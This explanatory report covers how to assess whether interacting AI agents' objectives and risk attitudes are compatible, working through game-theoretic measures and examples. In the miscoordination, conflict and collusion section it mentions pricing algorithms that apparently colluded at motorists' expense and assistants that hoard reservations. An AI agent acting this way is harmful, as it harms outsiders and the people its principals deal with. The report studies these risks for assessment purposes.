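# Assessing whether interacting AI agents' objectives and risk tolerances are compatible

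## What makes two parties' agents compatible?

An AI agent is a software system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal with little human supervision. Current agents run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. When two principals' agents interact, each may do its own job well and their dealings may still go badly, because their aims clash or because they accept different amounts of risk. Assessing their compatibility means judging how likely that is, preferably before they interact. Much of the vocabulary comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, and from decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty.

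Practical interest in this question is recent. Walmart uses Pactum's agents to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), and other vendors' software handles procurement negotiations for Boeing and BP. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a one-week classified-ads market among its San Francisco staff, agents represented both buyers and sellers. Exame's *Duas IAs podem fechar um acordo sozinhas?* (2026) reports that the agents of 69 employees closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total. Firms that use such agents still have to decide how much authority to give them, which PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) treats as an open question.

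### An urgent delivery

For example, a factory's production line has stopped because it needs one part. Its purchasing agent contacts the supplier's sales agent to arrange delivery by Friday, which is worth $8,000 to the factory and costs the supplier $1,000. For simplicity, each agent names a delivery fee of either $3,000 or $6,000 once, without seeing the other's figure, and the order goes through only if the figures match. The gains are as follows, with the factory's listed first.

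| | Supplier's agent names $3,000 | Supplier's agent names $6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **Factory's agent names $3,000** | $5,000 / $2,000 | $0 / $0 |
| **Factory's agent names $6,000** | $0 / $0 | $2,000 / $5,000 |

An agent's objective is what it acts to bring about, in this case a gain for its principal. A utility function represents an objective by assigning numbers to outcomes so that the agent prefers whichever option has the higher expected number (the average over possible outcomes, weighted by probability). For an agent that pursues only average profit, the numbers can be dollar amounts. The scale is arbitrary, so doubling every number or adding ten to each describes the same preferences.

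A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each party, such that no party gains by changing only its own. If both agents name $3,000, neither gains by switching, and the same is true if both name $6,000. In a third equilibrium, the agents choose at random, with the factory's agent naming the low fee five times in seven and the supplier's agent naming the high fee five times in seven. The part then fails to ship about 59% of the time. The definition doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents will play. If each names the figure that is best for its own principal, the figures differ and the line stays idle, although both firms would have preferred either deal to none.

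This is a mixed-motive interaction, meaning that the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Both gain from a delivery, but they prefer different fees. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) places the vast majority of real strategic interactions in this class.

### Service, fit and competence

When the part does not arrive, the factory's manager may well blame the purchasing agent, perhaps unfairly. An agent may have failed to serve its principal, the agents' objectives may be incompatible, or the agents may not be competent enough to reach a good outcome. These problems have different remedies, and a better purchasing agent will not help if the objectives are incompatible.

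*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) precisely separates problems of control from problems of cooperation. In a delegation game, each principal hands its choices to an agent, and the agents then play against one another. The game has one payoff table for what the agents pursue and another for what the principals want. A control problem is a difference between an agent's table and its principal's, while a cooperation problem is a bad result among the agents themselves. Either can come from mismatched preferences or from lack of ability, which gives four things to measure.

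In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway, worth 6 to a car, and a beach road, worth 2. If both take the same road, congestion reduces its value to each car by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. A car that takes the motorway has failed its principal if the passenger would rather have had the sea view. But if the passengers' preferences are the same as the cars', the motorway is the better choice whatever the other car does (3 against 2 if the other car takes the motorway, 6 against 0 if it takes the beach road). Both cars therefore take the motorway and get 3 each, although they would have averaged 4 if one had taken the beach road.

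Sourbut and colleagues prove that even when each agent serves its principal perfectly and plays without individual error, the principals can lose almost the entire difference between the best and worst possible outcomes in a game with only one equilibrium. For example, two agents might each get 99 if both hold back and 1 if both grab, while an agent that grabs alone gets 100 and leaves the other with 0. Each agent gets more by grabbing whatever the other does, so both grab, and each principal ends up with 1 when it could have had 99. Making either agent more loyal to its principal would not change this result.

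Agents that are compatible with each other can also serve their own users less well. Prothom Alo's *মানুষের মতো দর–কষাকষি করতে এআই এজেন্টকে প্রশিক্ষণ দিচ্ছে অ্যানথ্রপিক*, a Bangladeshi newspaper report, describes an Anthropic test in which employees traded books through agents. Agents told to bargain hard got somewhat better deals, while cooperative agents sometimes accepted lower-ranked books so that everyone got something. An observer of the whole market might call the cooperative agents more compatible, but an employee who got a lower-ranked book might reasonably disagree.

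*Project Deal* offers modest evidence that competence matters too. When Anthropic assigned models at random, agents running on its larger model, Opus, closed about two more deals on average than agents running on the smaller Haiku. Exame adds that participants did not always notice the difference in their results. A principal can therefore do worse because its agent is weaker, with no conflict of objectives to signal the problem. Sourbut and colleagues also show that for any degree of imperfection, however slight, there are games in which perfect agents reach the ideal outcome but slightly imperfect ones can end up close to the worst. Many games are much more forgiving, but because the unforgiving ones are possible, one cannot infer a pair's safety from its members' error rates.

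### Two meanings of "risk tolerance"

So far, delivery has been certain once the agents agree. Now suppose they must also choose a carrier. The cheaper carrier saves each firm $500 but has a 5% chance of delivering after Friday. A late part costs each firm $8,000, through idle time for the factory and contractual penalties for the supplier. The expected loss from lateness is $400 per firm, so the cheaper carrier leaves each firm $100 better off on average.

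Whether an agent should take it depends on its risk attitude, that is, on how it trades expected gain against the spread of possible outcomes. A risk-neutral agent looks only at the average. A risk-averse agent will give up some of the average for more certainty, and a risk-seeking agent will pay for the gamble. Decision theorists put a number on this. With a utility function u over money, absolute risk aversion is −u″/u′, which measures how sharply the function bends, and risk tolerance is its reciprocal. A convenient case is u(x) = −exp(−x/T), for which risk tolerance is the constant T, in dollars; a larger T means more willingness to gamble. One can then work out the certainty equivalent of the cheaper carrier's risk, the sure amount that an agent values exactly as much as the gamble. Here it is a sure cost:

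T × ln(0.95 + 0.05 × exp(8,000/T)).

For an agent with T = $50,000, this comes to about $432, which is less than the $500 saving, so the agent picks the cheaper carrier. For an agent with T = $5,000, it comes to about $902, so the agent pays for the dependable one. The two agents choose differently even though they agree on every fact about the carriers and on the value of every outcome.

In organisational governance, "risk tolerance" usually refers instead to a ceiling on the loss that the organisation will accept. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes where such a ceiling applies under ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management. An organisation first identifies and analyses its risks, then decides, based on its risk appetite, whether each is acceptable or needs treatment. For an agent, the result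 has to be expressed as a rule. *Agentic AI Could Make Net 30 Obsolete* (PYMNTS, 2026), which looks ahead to agents negotiating when firms pay their invoices, expects "hard authority limits" to help determine whether agents may close deals or only recommend them. A clearer name for this kind of ceiling is "risk limit", meaning the largest probability or size of loss that a principal will accept, whatever the expected gain.

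Two agents can match on one meaning of risk tolerance and differ on the other. If both agents have T = $50,000, both favour the cheaper carrier. But if the factory forbids any shipment with more than a 1% chance of lateness while the supplier permits 10%, the factory's agent must refuse that carrier, and a larger discount will not help. If both firms instead set the limit at 10%, but the factory's agent has T = $5,000 while the supplier's stays at $50,000, both carriers are permissible and the agents disagree about which to use. This disagreement is easier to settle, since a discount or a promise of compensation may win the cautious party's consent. An assessor who asks only whether the two firms have "similar risk tolerance" could miss either problem.

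### A working definition

In this report, two agents are compatible if the behaviour they can be expected to reach in a stated setting keeps every principal and affected outsider above an agreed minimum.

Each part of this definition matters. Suppose each firm in the delivery case must gain at least $1,000. Either fee would meet that minimum, but the agents are incompatible if they will probably name different fees. If the minimum were $3,000 each, no pair of agents could meet it, since both deals leave one firm with $2,000. But if the agents could also name $4,500, a match there would give each firm $3,500, so the same agents, with the same objectives, could be compatible. "Can be expected" also needs a probability, because a pair of agents that delivers 99 times in 100 might be reliable enough for a factory but not for a hospital.

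Outsiders matter to compatibility because agents can harm people who have no agent involved. In an essay for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva imagine agents running a laboratory experiment on dangerous pathogens and failing to coordinate on biosafety. Such a failure could sicken people who are not parties to the experiment.

Agents can be compatible without having the same aims. Chess opponents have exactly opposed aims, but their games harm no one because the rules limit what each can do and both accept by playing that they may lose. Hammond and colleagues point out that in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees its player a minimum result whatever the opponent does. This makes design easier, because a designer can build a strong player without knowing whom it will face.

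Identical aims are also not sufficient. Two drivers heading towards each other both want to avoid a crash, but they will crash if they swerve towards the same side of the road. Each driver can safely choose either side as long as the other chooses the opposite one. When interests are shared, the right move depends on the partner's move, and no strategy gives a player the guarantee that the chess player has.

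This definition is one of several options. Another would require the agents to achieve the highest total welfare for their principals, which is the standard Sourbut and colleagues use to measure losses, but a high total can hide a party that does badly. They also show that even flawless agents that are perfectly faithful to their principals are guaranteed only a Pareto-optimal outcome, one in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Both matched fees in the delivery case are Pareto-optimal, but the factory does much better under one than the other.

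In *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) ask for much more than an agreed minimum. Under what they call holistic alignment, an agent's objectives must align with those of other agents for the task at hand, without compromising the balance and plurality of users' preferences and values, and while ensuring humanity's well-being. In their example, the agents of an aid organisation, two governments and a logistics company must deliver medical supplies together after an earthquake. All share the goal of effective delivery, but the aid organisation wants to go by need, the governments want their own citizens served first, and the company wants to keep its costs down. The example shows why agreement on the task is not enough. However, the definition is hard to apply as a test, because an assessor would have to settle what humanity's well-being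 demands before judging even a parts delivery. An agreed minimum is more modest, and an assessor can check it. But a low enough minimum makes any two agents compatible, so the value of a verdict depends on the minimum used.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups of agents by what the agents pursue and by whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

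Agents with the same objective can still fail to cooperate, which is called miscoordination. In one experiment, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, on American driving conventions, under which traffic moves right for emergency vehicles, and another on Indian conventions, under which it moves left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. These models are now several generations old. The result matters for situations in which agents have no time to talk, since otherwise they could agree on a side.

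They use "conflict" to mean any outcome of a mixed-motive interaction that is not Pareto-optimal, so the undelivered part counts as a conflict even though nobody quarrelled. Their everyday example is an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. This serves the user well, but if every assistant did it, nobody could get a table.

Collusion is unwanted cooperation, typically in secret and at someone else's expense. After German petrol stations began adopting pricing algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competing stations. Hammond and colleagues take this as a strong sign that the algorithms had adapted to one another at motorists' expense. The station owners benefited, so a definition of compatibility that considered only the agents' principals would wrongly count these algorithms as compatible, despite the apparent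 harm to motorists.

Hammond and colleagues' classification leaves out failures caused by incompetence or security holes, which they treat separately as risk factors, so it applies mostly to the fit between objectives. They expect miscoordination to ease as agents get better at communicating and reasoning about one another. They don't expect the same of conflict and collusion, which involve a tension between the agents' objectives and the outcome people want, and which more capable agents may make worse.

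## How can conflict between objectives be measured?

Both firms in the delivery example wanted the part to arrive and disagreed only about the fee. An assessor who wants to compare that pair of agents with another, or to set a threshold for allowing agents to deal with each other, needs to express the disagreement as a number.

Sourbut and colleagues distinguish four problems and propose a measure for each. Individual alignment compares an agent's preferences with its principal's, and collective alignment compares the agents' preferences with one another. Individual capability depends on how well an agent pursues its own preferences, and collective capability depends on how much the agents gain by working together. Each measure ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 is best, and a high score on one does not limit the scores on the others.

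Their game of two self-driving cars is small enough to work through by hand. These are its full payoffs, with the first car or passenger listed first.

| First car / second car | Cars' payoffs | Passengers' payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway / motorway | 3 / 3 | 2 / 3 |
| Motorway / beach road | 6 / 2 | 3 / 3 |
| Beach road / motorway | 2 / 6 | 4 / 6 |
| Beach road / beach road | 0 / 0 | 3 / 0 |

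As before, both cars take the motorway and average 3, although they could average 4 by splitting up. The "ideal" average is 6, but no outcome achieves it because each car would need the motorway to itself. The gap between 4 and 6 comes from conflict between the cars' objectives, while the gap between 3 and 4 comes from their failure to cooperate.

### Why payoffs need rescaling

The scale of a utility function is arbitrary, so an assessor could record the first car's payoffs as either 3, 6, 2 and 0 or 103, 106, 102 and 100. Subtracting one list from the other could then suggest a large disagreement, even though both lists represent the same car's preferences.

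The remedy is to normalise each list before comparing it with another. If u is an agent's list of payoffs, with one entry per outcome, the normalised list is

ũ = (u − c) / m.

The assessor subtracts c, the average of the entries, from each entry, then divides the results by m, the square root of the sum of their squares. Two normalised lists are identical exactly when they describe the same preferences. For the first car, c is 2.75 and m is 4.33, so the normalised list is 0.06, 0.75, −0.17 and −0.64.

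Sourbut and colleagues allow other centres and other ways of measuring length, provided that only exactly opposite preferences count as maximally far apart. Measuring length by the largest entry alone breaks this rule, but they use it in one worked example because it gives simpler numbers.

### Two scores for alignment

Individual alignment is

IA = 1 − ½ ‖p̃ − ũ‖,

where p̃ is the principal's normalised list, ũ is the agent's, and the double bars stand for length, measured as before. Identical preferences give 1 and opposite preferences give 0. The first passenger would like the sea view and has a car that prefers the motorway, so this pair scores only 0.24. The second passenger and car score 0.90. The difference has consequences even if the cars learn to cooperate. Either way of splitting up gives the cars 8 in total, so they have no collective reason to favour one over the other. But the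 passengers get 10 between them if the first car takes the beach road, and only 6 if the second one does.

For collective alignment, one compares each agent with an imaginary agent that pursues the sum of everyone's utilities:

CA = 1 − Σ (mᵢ / M) × ‖w − ũᵢ‖, where w = Σ (uᵢ − cᵢ) / M.

The sums run over the agents. For agent i, uᵢ is the list of payoffs, cᵢ is its average, mᵢ is its length after centring and ũᵢ is the normalised list. M is the sum of all the mᵢ, and w is the imaginary agent's list. The factor mᵢ/M gives more weight to agents whose payoffs vary more, on the assumption that these agents have stronger preferences.

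The two cars have the same m, so they count equally, and w works out at 0.06, 0.29, 0.29 and −0.64. Each car's normalised list lies 0.65 away from it. Collective alignment is therefore about 0.35. (With the largest entry as the measure of length, Sourbut and colleagues get one third.)

When two agents' payoffs vary equally, exactly opposed preferences score 0 on this scale, but uncorrelated preferences score 0.29, not the 0.5 a reader might expect. The cars' preferences are therefore only slightly more aligned than unrelated ones. The factory's and supplier's agents, which both get nothing if their figures differ, score 0.48. This is higher than the cars' score, even though the factory and supplier may well end up with no deal.

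### Two scores for capability

An agent's individual capability is the share of the available gain that it gets, given what the other agents do. When the other car is on the motorway, a car can get 3 by joining it or 2 by taking the beach road. If it picks the motorway seven times in ten, it averages 2.7, which is 70% of the way from its worst reply to its best, so its individual capability is 0.7. The definition applies to any kind of error, whether the agent miscalculates or acts at random.

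Collective capability measures how much agents improve welfare over the worst equilibrium, which self-interested agents might settle for, as a fraction of the largest improvement they could attain. Two perfectly rational cars that always congest the motorway score 0. They score 0.5 if their welfare averages 3.5, and 1 if they always split up. The score doesn't depend on whether they coordinate by talking, taking turns or following a convention. If the agents also make individual mistakes, the baseline is the worst result that mistakes of that size could produce, instead of the worst equilibrium.

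Telling the two kinds of capability apart takes some care. A car that takes the beach road to leave the motorway free for the other car is making its worst reply. An assessor who judged it on that journey alone would conclude that it had no individual capability, when it might have been keeping a bargain. Observing the agents both separately and together helps, and the method for estimating these scores requires it.

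### How much the scores reveal about losses

The main theorem of Sourbut and colleagues bounds how far the principals' average welfare can fall below the best they could get. Part of the bound depends on individual alignment. It increases as agents' preferences depart from their principals', and increases faster for principals whose payoffs vary more. Another part depends on capability and covers both the agents' mistakes and the gains from cooperation that they fail to achieve. The bound also includes a correction for unequal weighting. If the agents' utilities give one party more weight, relative to the other, than the principals' utilities do, the agents can make a trade-off that raises their own total utility and lowers the principals'. The correction is zero when the relative weights match or when all the agents have identical preferences.

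Collective alignment is useful mainly because it can be used, through a separate result, to put an upper limit on the gap between the ideal average and the best attainable one. For the cars, the limit is 2.83 and the actual gap is 2. A sufficiently high score therefore means that some outcome comes close to giving everyone their favourite result, though the agents may not reach it.

They may miss it almost completely. Sourbut and colleagues prove this with the traveller's dilemma, a standard game theory puzzle. In one version, an airline has lost two identical suitcases, and each owner's agent names a claim between $1 and $100. If the claims match, both owners receive that amount. If they differ, the owner with the lower claim receives that claim plus $2, and the other receives the lower claim minus $1.

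If both agents claim $100, each owner receives $100. But an agent that expects the other to claim $100 does better by claiming $99, which earns its owner $101. The other agent then does better by claiming $98. The same reasoning applies to every claim above $1, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim $1. Yet collective alignment in this game is about 0.94, because nearly all the variation in either owner's payoff comes from the size of the lower claim, which both owners want to be high. If the maximum claim is $1,000, collective alignment rises to 0.99, but the equilibrium stays at $1.

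The two agents agree about almost everything, but their one small disagreement determines what each of them does. Real agents might not undercut each other as far as Nash equilibrium predicts. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, point out that observed play has repeatedly departed from it. Still, an assessor who approved the pair because they scored 0.94 would have no protection if they did play as predicted. The score reflects the size of payoffs across all outcomes, whereas an agent's choice depends on the differences between its available options.

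### Tests on random games

Sourbut and colleagues tested how welfare depends on each score in less contrived cases by varying one score at a time and holding the others at 0.9. For each value, they generated 25 random games with about ten outcomes each, found the outcomes that agents with those scores could reach, and averaged the principals' welfare over them. Welfare rose with every score. The two kinds of alignment mattered more than the two kinds of capability, which they attributed to coordination being easy in such small games. The general pattern held in games with up to about a thousand outcomes, though the theoretical upper bounds on losses became looser.

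These results are stronger evidence for the mathematics than for any forecast about deployed agents. No agents played the games. The researchers used the collective capability score to select which outcomes to average, so it is unsurprising that higher scores went with higher welfare. They also left out randomised strategies, because there is no known practical way to find all the approximate equilibria of that kind in large games.

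*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) provides separate evidence that a misalignment score can predict results, though it studies a different problem, in which one user relies on several AI systems whose objectives differ from hers. In simulations with up to six systems, groups with lower misalignment scores gave the user much better results at equilibrium. The user also did at least as well as the theory guaranteed, and usually better.

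A second experiment in the delegation-games paper tested whether an assessor could estimate the four scores from limited data. Sourbut and colleagues generated 100 random games of various sizes, the largest with about 10,000 outcomes, and sampled some of the outcomes with their payoffs. They could estimate alignment far more accurately than capability. An assessor can estimate alignment just by comparing payoffs at the sampled outcomes, but estimating capability means comparing what the agents achieved with what they could have achieved. Agents whose abilities don't change may never show what else they could have achieved.

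If all utilities are at least zero, dividing the lowest welfare the agents reach together by the highest gives an estimated upper limit on their collective capability score. This works only if the agents eventually show everything they can do. For two cars that congested the motorway on every observed trip, the limit would be 3/3 = 1, which rules out no possible score, even though the cars had captured none of the gain from cooperating.

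Even the alignment estimate is harder to obtain in practice than in the experiment, because the researchers supplied the utilities along with the outcomes. Someone assessing real agents would usually have to infer the utilities from behaviour.

### The price of anarchy

Older measures avoid some of these difficulties by starting from outcomes. The price of anarchy, which Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou introduced in 1999, is the best attainable total welfare divided by the total at the worst Nash equilibrium. For the two cars, it is 8/6, or 1.33. For the traveller's dilemma with claims up to $100, it is 100, which means the worst equilibrium yields a hundredth of the best total welfare, a danger not apparent from the game's collective alignment of 0.94. The price of anarchy inspired Sourbut and colleagues' measure of collective capability.

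The price of anarchy is more informative alongside the price of stability, which uses the best equilibrium instead of the worst. In the delivery example's worst equilibrium, both agents choose their fees at random. The firms gain about $2,857 in total on average, compared with $7,000 if the fees match, so the price of anarchy is 2.45. The price of stability is 1, because either matched fee is an equilibrium and yields the full $7,000. A convention about which fee to name would therefore solve the firms' problem. For the cars, both ratios are 1.33, and no convention will help as long as each car is free to choose the motorway.

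Neither ratio shows who bears the loss. Both also depend on where the utility scale starts. Adding ten to each car's payoffs leaves the preferences and the equilibrium unchanged, yet the price of anarchy falls from 1.33 to 1.08. Collective capability doesn't depend on that starting point, because it is a ratio of differences.

### The coco value

The coco value, short for cooperative-competitive value, is one way to calculate what two players could achieve if they could sign a binding contract and pay each other. Kalai and Kalai split every two-player game into two simpler games. If the players would receive a and b in some outcome, the cooperative game gives each of them (a + b)/2, while the competitive game gives the first player (a − b)/2 and the second player the negative of that. A player's coco value is the highest payoff in the cooperative game plus what that player gets when both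 play the competitive game as well as possible.

In their example, two hot-dog vendors must each choose between a beach with 200 customers and an airport with 80. The first vendor earns $3 per customer and the second earns $1, and they share the customers equally if they choose the same place. Without an agreement, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. If the second vendor went to the airport instead, their total would rise to $680, but the second vendor would earn only $80. The coco value splits the $680 into $340 each, then moves $100, the value of the competitive game to the first vendor, from the second vendor's share to the first's. This gives them $440 and $240, which they can achieve if the first vendor pays the second $160 to go to the airport.

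For the two cars, the coco value is 4 each, so the car on the motorway pays 2 to the other. For the delivery, it is $3,500 for each firm, the same split a $4,500 fee would produce. Kalai and Kalai show that the coco value is the only solution that satisfies five conditions, including that the total payoff is as large as possible and that a player never loses by gaining an extra option.

Kalai and Kalai present the value as a recommendation to the parties or their arbitrator, not as a prediction of what agents will do. It assumes binding agreements, payments between the players and indifference to risk. In a longer paper of the same year, *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, they explain that it covers only two players because the solution they use for the competitive game exists only for two. They extend the theory to private information, but only where the parties can check the facts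 afterwards, as they can with a weather forecast but not with a buyer's pleasure in a painting. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023) extends the value to more players and to games that unfold over time.

*Pointwise Convergence in Games with Conflicting Interest* (2025) explains another way to divide a game into agreement and opposition, which works for any number of players. Every game is the sum of a potential game, in which a single function tracks every player's incentives, and a harmonic game, in which the players' incentives oppose one another. By this classification, the two cars have fully aligned interests. A function that equals 0 when both take the beach road, 6 when they split up and 7 when both take the motorway changes by exactly as much as a car's payoff whenever that car changes its route. But the function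 is highest when the motorway is congested, so "aligned" here means only that the cars' incentives lead towards the same outcome, which can be worse for both of them than another.

Two agents can be equally opposed to each other but have unequal power over each other. *Mapping Power Relations* (De Luca, 2025) measures one player's power over another as the share of the other's possible payoff range that it controls. The calculation compares the second player's payoff if the first wanted only to help it with its payoff if the first wanted only to harm it. Each car can leave the other with a payoff of 6 by giving way or 3 by insisting on the motorway. Possible payoffs range from 0 to 6, so each car controls half of the other's range. Power could be much more unequal between a factory and its only possible supplier, and a collective alignment score wouldn't reveal this.

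### The probabilistic misalignment score

All of these methods need a table of payoffs, which few assessors have. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, propose a measure that needs less information. They divide the agents' interactions into "problem areas" and record one goal per agent in each area. Someone then supplies the probability that each pair of goals is incompatible and a weight between 0 and 1 for how much each agent cares about the area. A pair's misalignment is the probability of incompatibility multiplied by the geometric mean of the two weights. The overall score is the average over all pairs of agents and all areas.

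One of the paper's cases involves a customer, a retailer and the retailer's recommendation system. In grocery shopping, each pair of goals is assigned a 0.1 chance of conflict, and the conflict score is 0.09. In household goods, the customer wants to avoid impulse buying while the system maximises the value of the basket. That pair of goals is assigned a 0.9 chance of conflict, and the score is 0.42. The overall score is 0.26. The method can therefore show where agents clash. Unlike the coco value, it can also handle large mixed populations of people and machines.

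However, the user has to supply the conflict probabilities, so the score summarises someone's judgement about conflict and doesn't detect it independently. The score also depends on how the goals are worded, because two agents with the same goal have no conflict by definition. If an assessor records both cars' goal as "to use the motorway", their misalignment is 0. If the assessor records the goals of the same cars on the same roads as "first car alone on the motorway" and "second car alone on the motorway", it can be as high as 1.

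Averaging conflict scores over problem areas can hide the area that matters most, so an assessor would do better to look at the worst area. Kierans and colleagues also model a self-driving car that meets an unexpected pedestrian, with eight problem areas ranging from hitting the pedestrian to keeping an appropriate speed. Even if one car and one pedestrian conflict completely in every area, the model's weights give an average score of only about 0.21. The score for collisions with pedestrians alone would be 0.70. The other seven areas lower the average, mainly because the pedestrian hardly cares about them.

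Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't address whether an agent's actions turn out well or badly for that agent. This also limits the model's use as a test of compatibility, since the working definition depends on what each party ends up with.

### Comparing one party's utility with another's

A more basic objection applies to collective alignment and many of the other measures. Adding the factory's utility to the supplier's assumes that one unit for the factory is worth as much as one unit for the supplier, but nothing in their utility functions determines whether it is.

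A game from Kalai and Kalai has two outcomes. If the first player declines to act, nobody gains or loses. If it makes a sacrifice, it loses $1 and the other player gains $3. The players rank the outcomes in opposite order, but their collective alignment is 0.25 when a dollar counts equally for both, because the gain is larger than the loss. If a dollar counts three times as much for the first player, the gain and the loss cancel out and collective alignment drops to 0, even though neither player's own preferences have changed.

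Collective alignment in the car example also depends on how payoffs are scaled. Multiplying the first car's payoffs by ten changes neither its preferences nor its behaviour, but it raises collective alignment from 0.35 to 0.78. Multiplying them by a hundred, for example by recording them in cents instead of dollars, raises it to 0.97. The score approaches 1 because the first car's utility comes to dominate the sum used to represent everyone's welfare. Individual alignment is unaffected because each list in the comparison is normalised separately.

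Sourbut and colleagues consider average welfare a reasonable starting point for human principals, but they accept that an artificial agent's utility may have nothing to do with wellbeing, and that different agents' utilities may not be comparable. They reply that cooperation consists of changes that benefit some party and harm none, which one can recognise without comparing or adding utilities. Mathematical results going back to the 1950s show that if agents cooperate until no such change remains, one can generally describe them as though they were maximising some weighted sum of their utilities. The weights might reflect the agents' instructions or the exchange rates between goods, and they need not be fair.

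This is a good defence of using weights to describe past cooperation. It helps less when an assessor wants a score beforehand, because different weights give different scores and the agents' preferences don't determine which weights to use. An assessor could count every party equally by scaling all the lists to the same vector length before combining them. The score would then no longer depend on units, but a firm with $10 at stake would count as much as one with $10 million at stake.

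The assessor must also decide how much weight to give each outcome. Suppose the beach road is dangerous when crowded, so that each driver gets −10 if both take it. Both still choose the motorway, and they still average 3 when they could have averaged 4. But collective alignment rises to 0.77, because both drivers now strongly want to avoid crowding the beach road, which neither was going to take. Sourbut and colleagues reject weighting outcomes by likelihood as a general solution, because people who disagree about an outcome still disagree about it if it never happens. Likelihood also depends on how capable the agents are, and they want to measure alignment separately from capability.

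That reasoning is sound if the aim is to describe preferences. An assessor of compatibility instead wants to predict what a particular pair of agents will do in a particular setting, so an outcome that neither would ever choose should not double the score. Sourbut and colleagues allow other weightings. They note that if outcomes are weighted by how often they occur in actual play, the distance between two normalised lists depends only on the correlation between the parties' payoffs. But an assessor would have to know how the agents will play before calculating this distance.

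*The Axiom of Consent* (2026) also measures alignment as a correlation, and it makes the choice of how to weight outcomes explicit by including the weights in the definition. It adds that totals across agents are meaningful only if someone has declared the agents' scales comparable. A score of 0.35 with no stated weights is therefore incomplete, and two scores are comparable only if the assessors used the same weights. Calculating the score under several plausible weightings and reporting the range would be more informative. If a pair of agents looks compatible only when one firm's dollars count ten times as much as the other's, the firms should know that before they rely on the result.

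Money is a practical common scale for two firms that trade in the same currency, but an $8,000 loss might be routine for a factory and ruinous for a small supplier. Amounts of money also represent an agent's utility only if the agent is risk-neutral.

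## How do differences in risk attitude cause coordination to fail?

Two agents can have the same information, rank every certain payoff in the same order and want the same joint outcome, yet fail to reach it because one is more cautious than the other. The standard example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose between stag and hare without seeing the other's choice. Catching a stag takes both hunters, but either can catch a hare alone. The table gives one hunter's payoffs, and the other hunter faces the same table.

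| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4 | 0 |
| **Hunt hare** | 2 | 2 |

For two firms, the stag might be a shared truck that runs only if both book it, and the hare might be an ordinary delivery that either firm can arrange alone.

Suppose an agent thinks its partner will hunt stag with probability p. Hunting stag then has an expected payoff of 4p and hunting hare has a payoff of 2, so a risk-neutral agent hunts stag if p is at least 0.5. A more cautious agent might have a utility equal to the square root of its payoff. Its expected utility is then 2p from hunting stag and about 1.41 from hunting hare, so it hunts stag only if p is at least about 0.71.

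If these two agents are paired and both know that six in ten unfamiliar partners have hunted stag in the past, each sets p at 0.6. The risk-neutral agent hunts stag and gets 0, while the cautious agent hunts hare and gets 2, though both could have got 4 by hunting stag. With the same information, two risk-neutral agents would get 4 each and two cautious agents would get 2 each. If the agreed minimum is 2 for each principal, only the mixed pair is incompatible.

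The mixed pair fails in this way whenever both agents estimate p to be between 0.5 and 0.71. This range widens as their thresholds move further apart. But two agents with identical risk attitudes can also fail if their estimates differ, for example if two risk-neutral agents set p at 0.45 and 0.55. An assessor therefore can't tell from seeing one agent hunt stag alone whether the agents differ in caution or in what each expects of the other.

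Letting the agents see each other's plans may or may not help. If only the cautious agent learns its partner's plan, it joins the stag hunt and both get 4. If only the risk-neutral agent learns its partner's plan, it switches to hare and both get 2. If both learn each other's plans at the same time and both react, they swap choices and fail to coordinate again.

The same difference in risk attitude can also lead an agent to make a choice its principal would not. In this game, a risk-neutral principal and an agent with square-root utility would choose differently at p = 0.6, even though their individual alignment is 0.86 on Sourbut and colleagues' measure.

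### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

It is a Nash equilibrium for both agents to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (Harsanyi and Selten, 1988) proposes two criteria for choosing between equilibria. One is payoff dominance, which holds when every player gets more in one equilibrium than in the other. Stag payoff-dominates hare however risk-averse the agents are, because even the most cautious agent prefers a sure 4 to a sure 2.

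Risk dominance accounts for uncertainty about the partner. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, give the test for two players with two options each. For each equilibrium, they multiply the amounts the two players would each lose by being the only one to depart from it. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. If the players are interchangeable, the risk-dominant option is the one with the higher expected payoff against a partner who is equally likely to choose either.

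In a stag hunt between two risk-neutral agents, each loses 2 by leaving joint stag and 2 by leaving joint hare. The product of the two agents' losses is 4 in both cases, so neither equilibrium is risk-dominant. If each agent's utility is instead the square root of its payoff, the losses are 0.59 for leaving stag and 1.41 for leaving hare, and the products are 0.34 and 2. Any degree of risk aversion makes hare risk-dominant, because a risk-averse agent's utility from a payoff of 2 is more than halfway between its utilities from 0 and 4.

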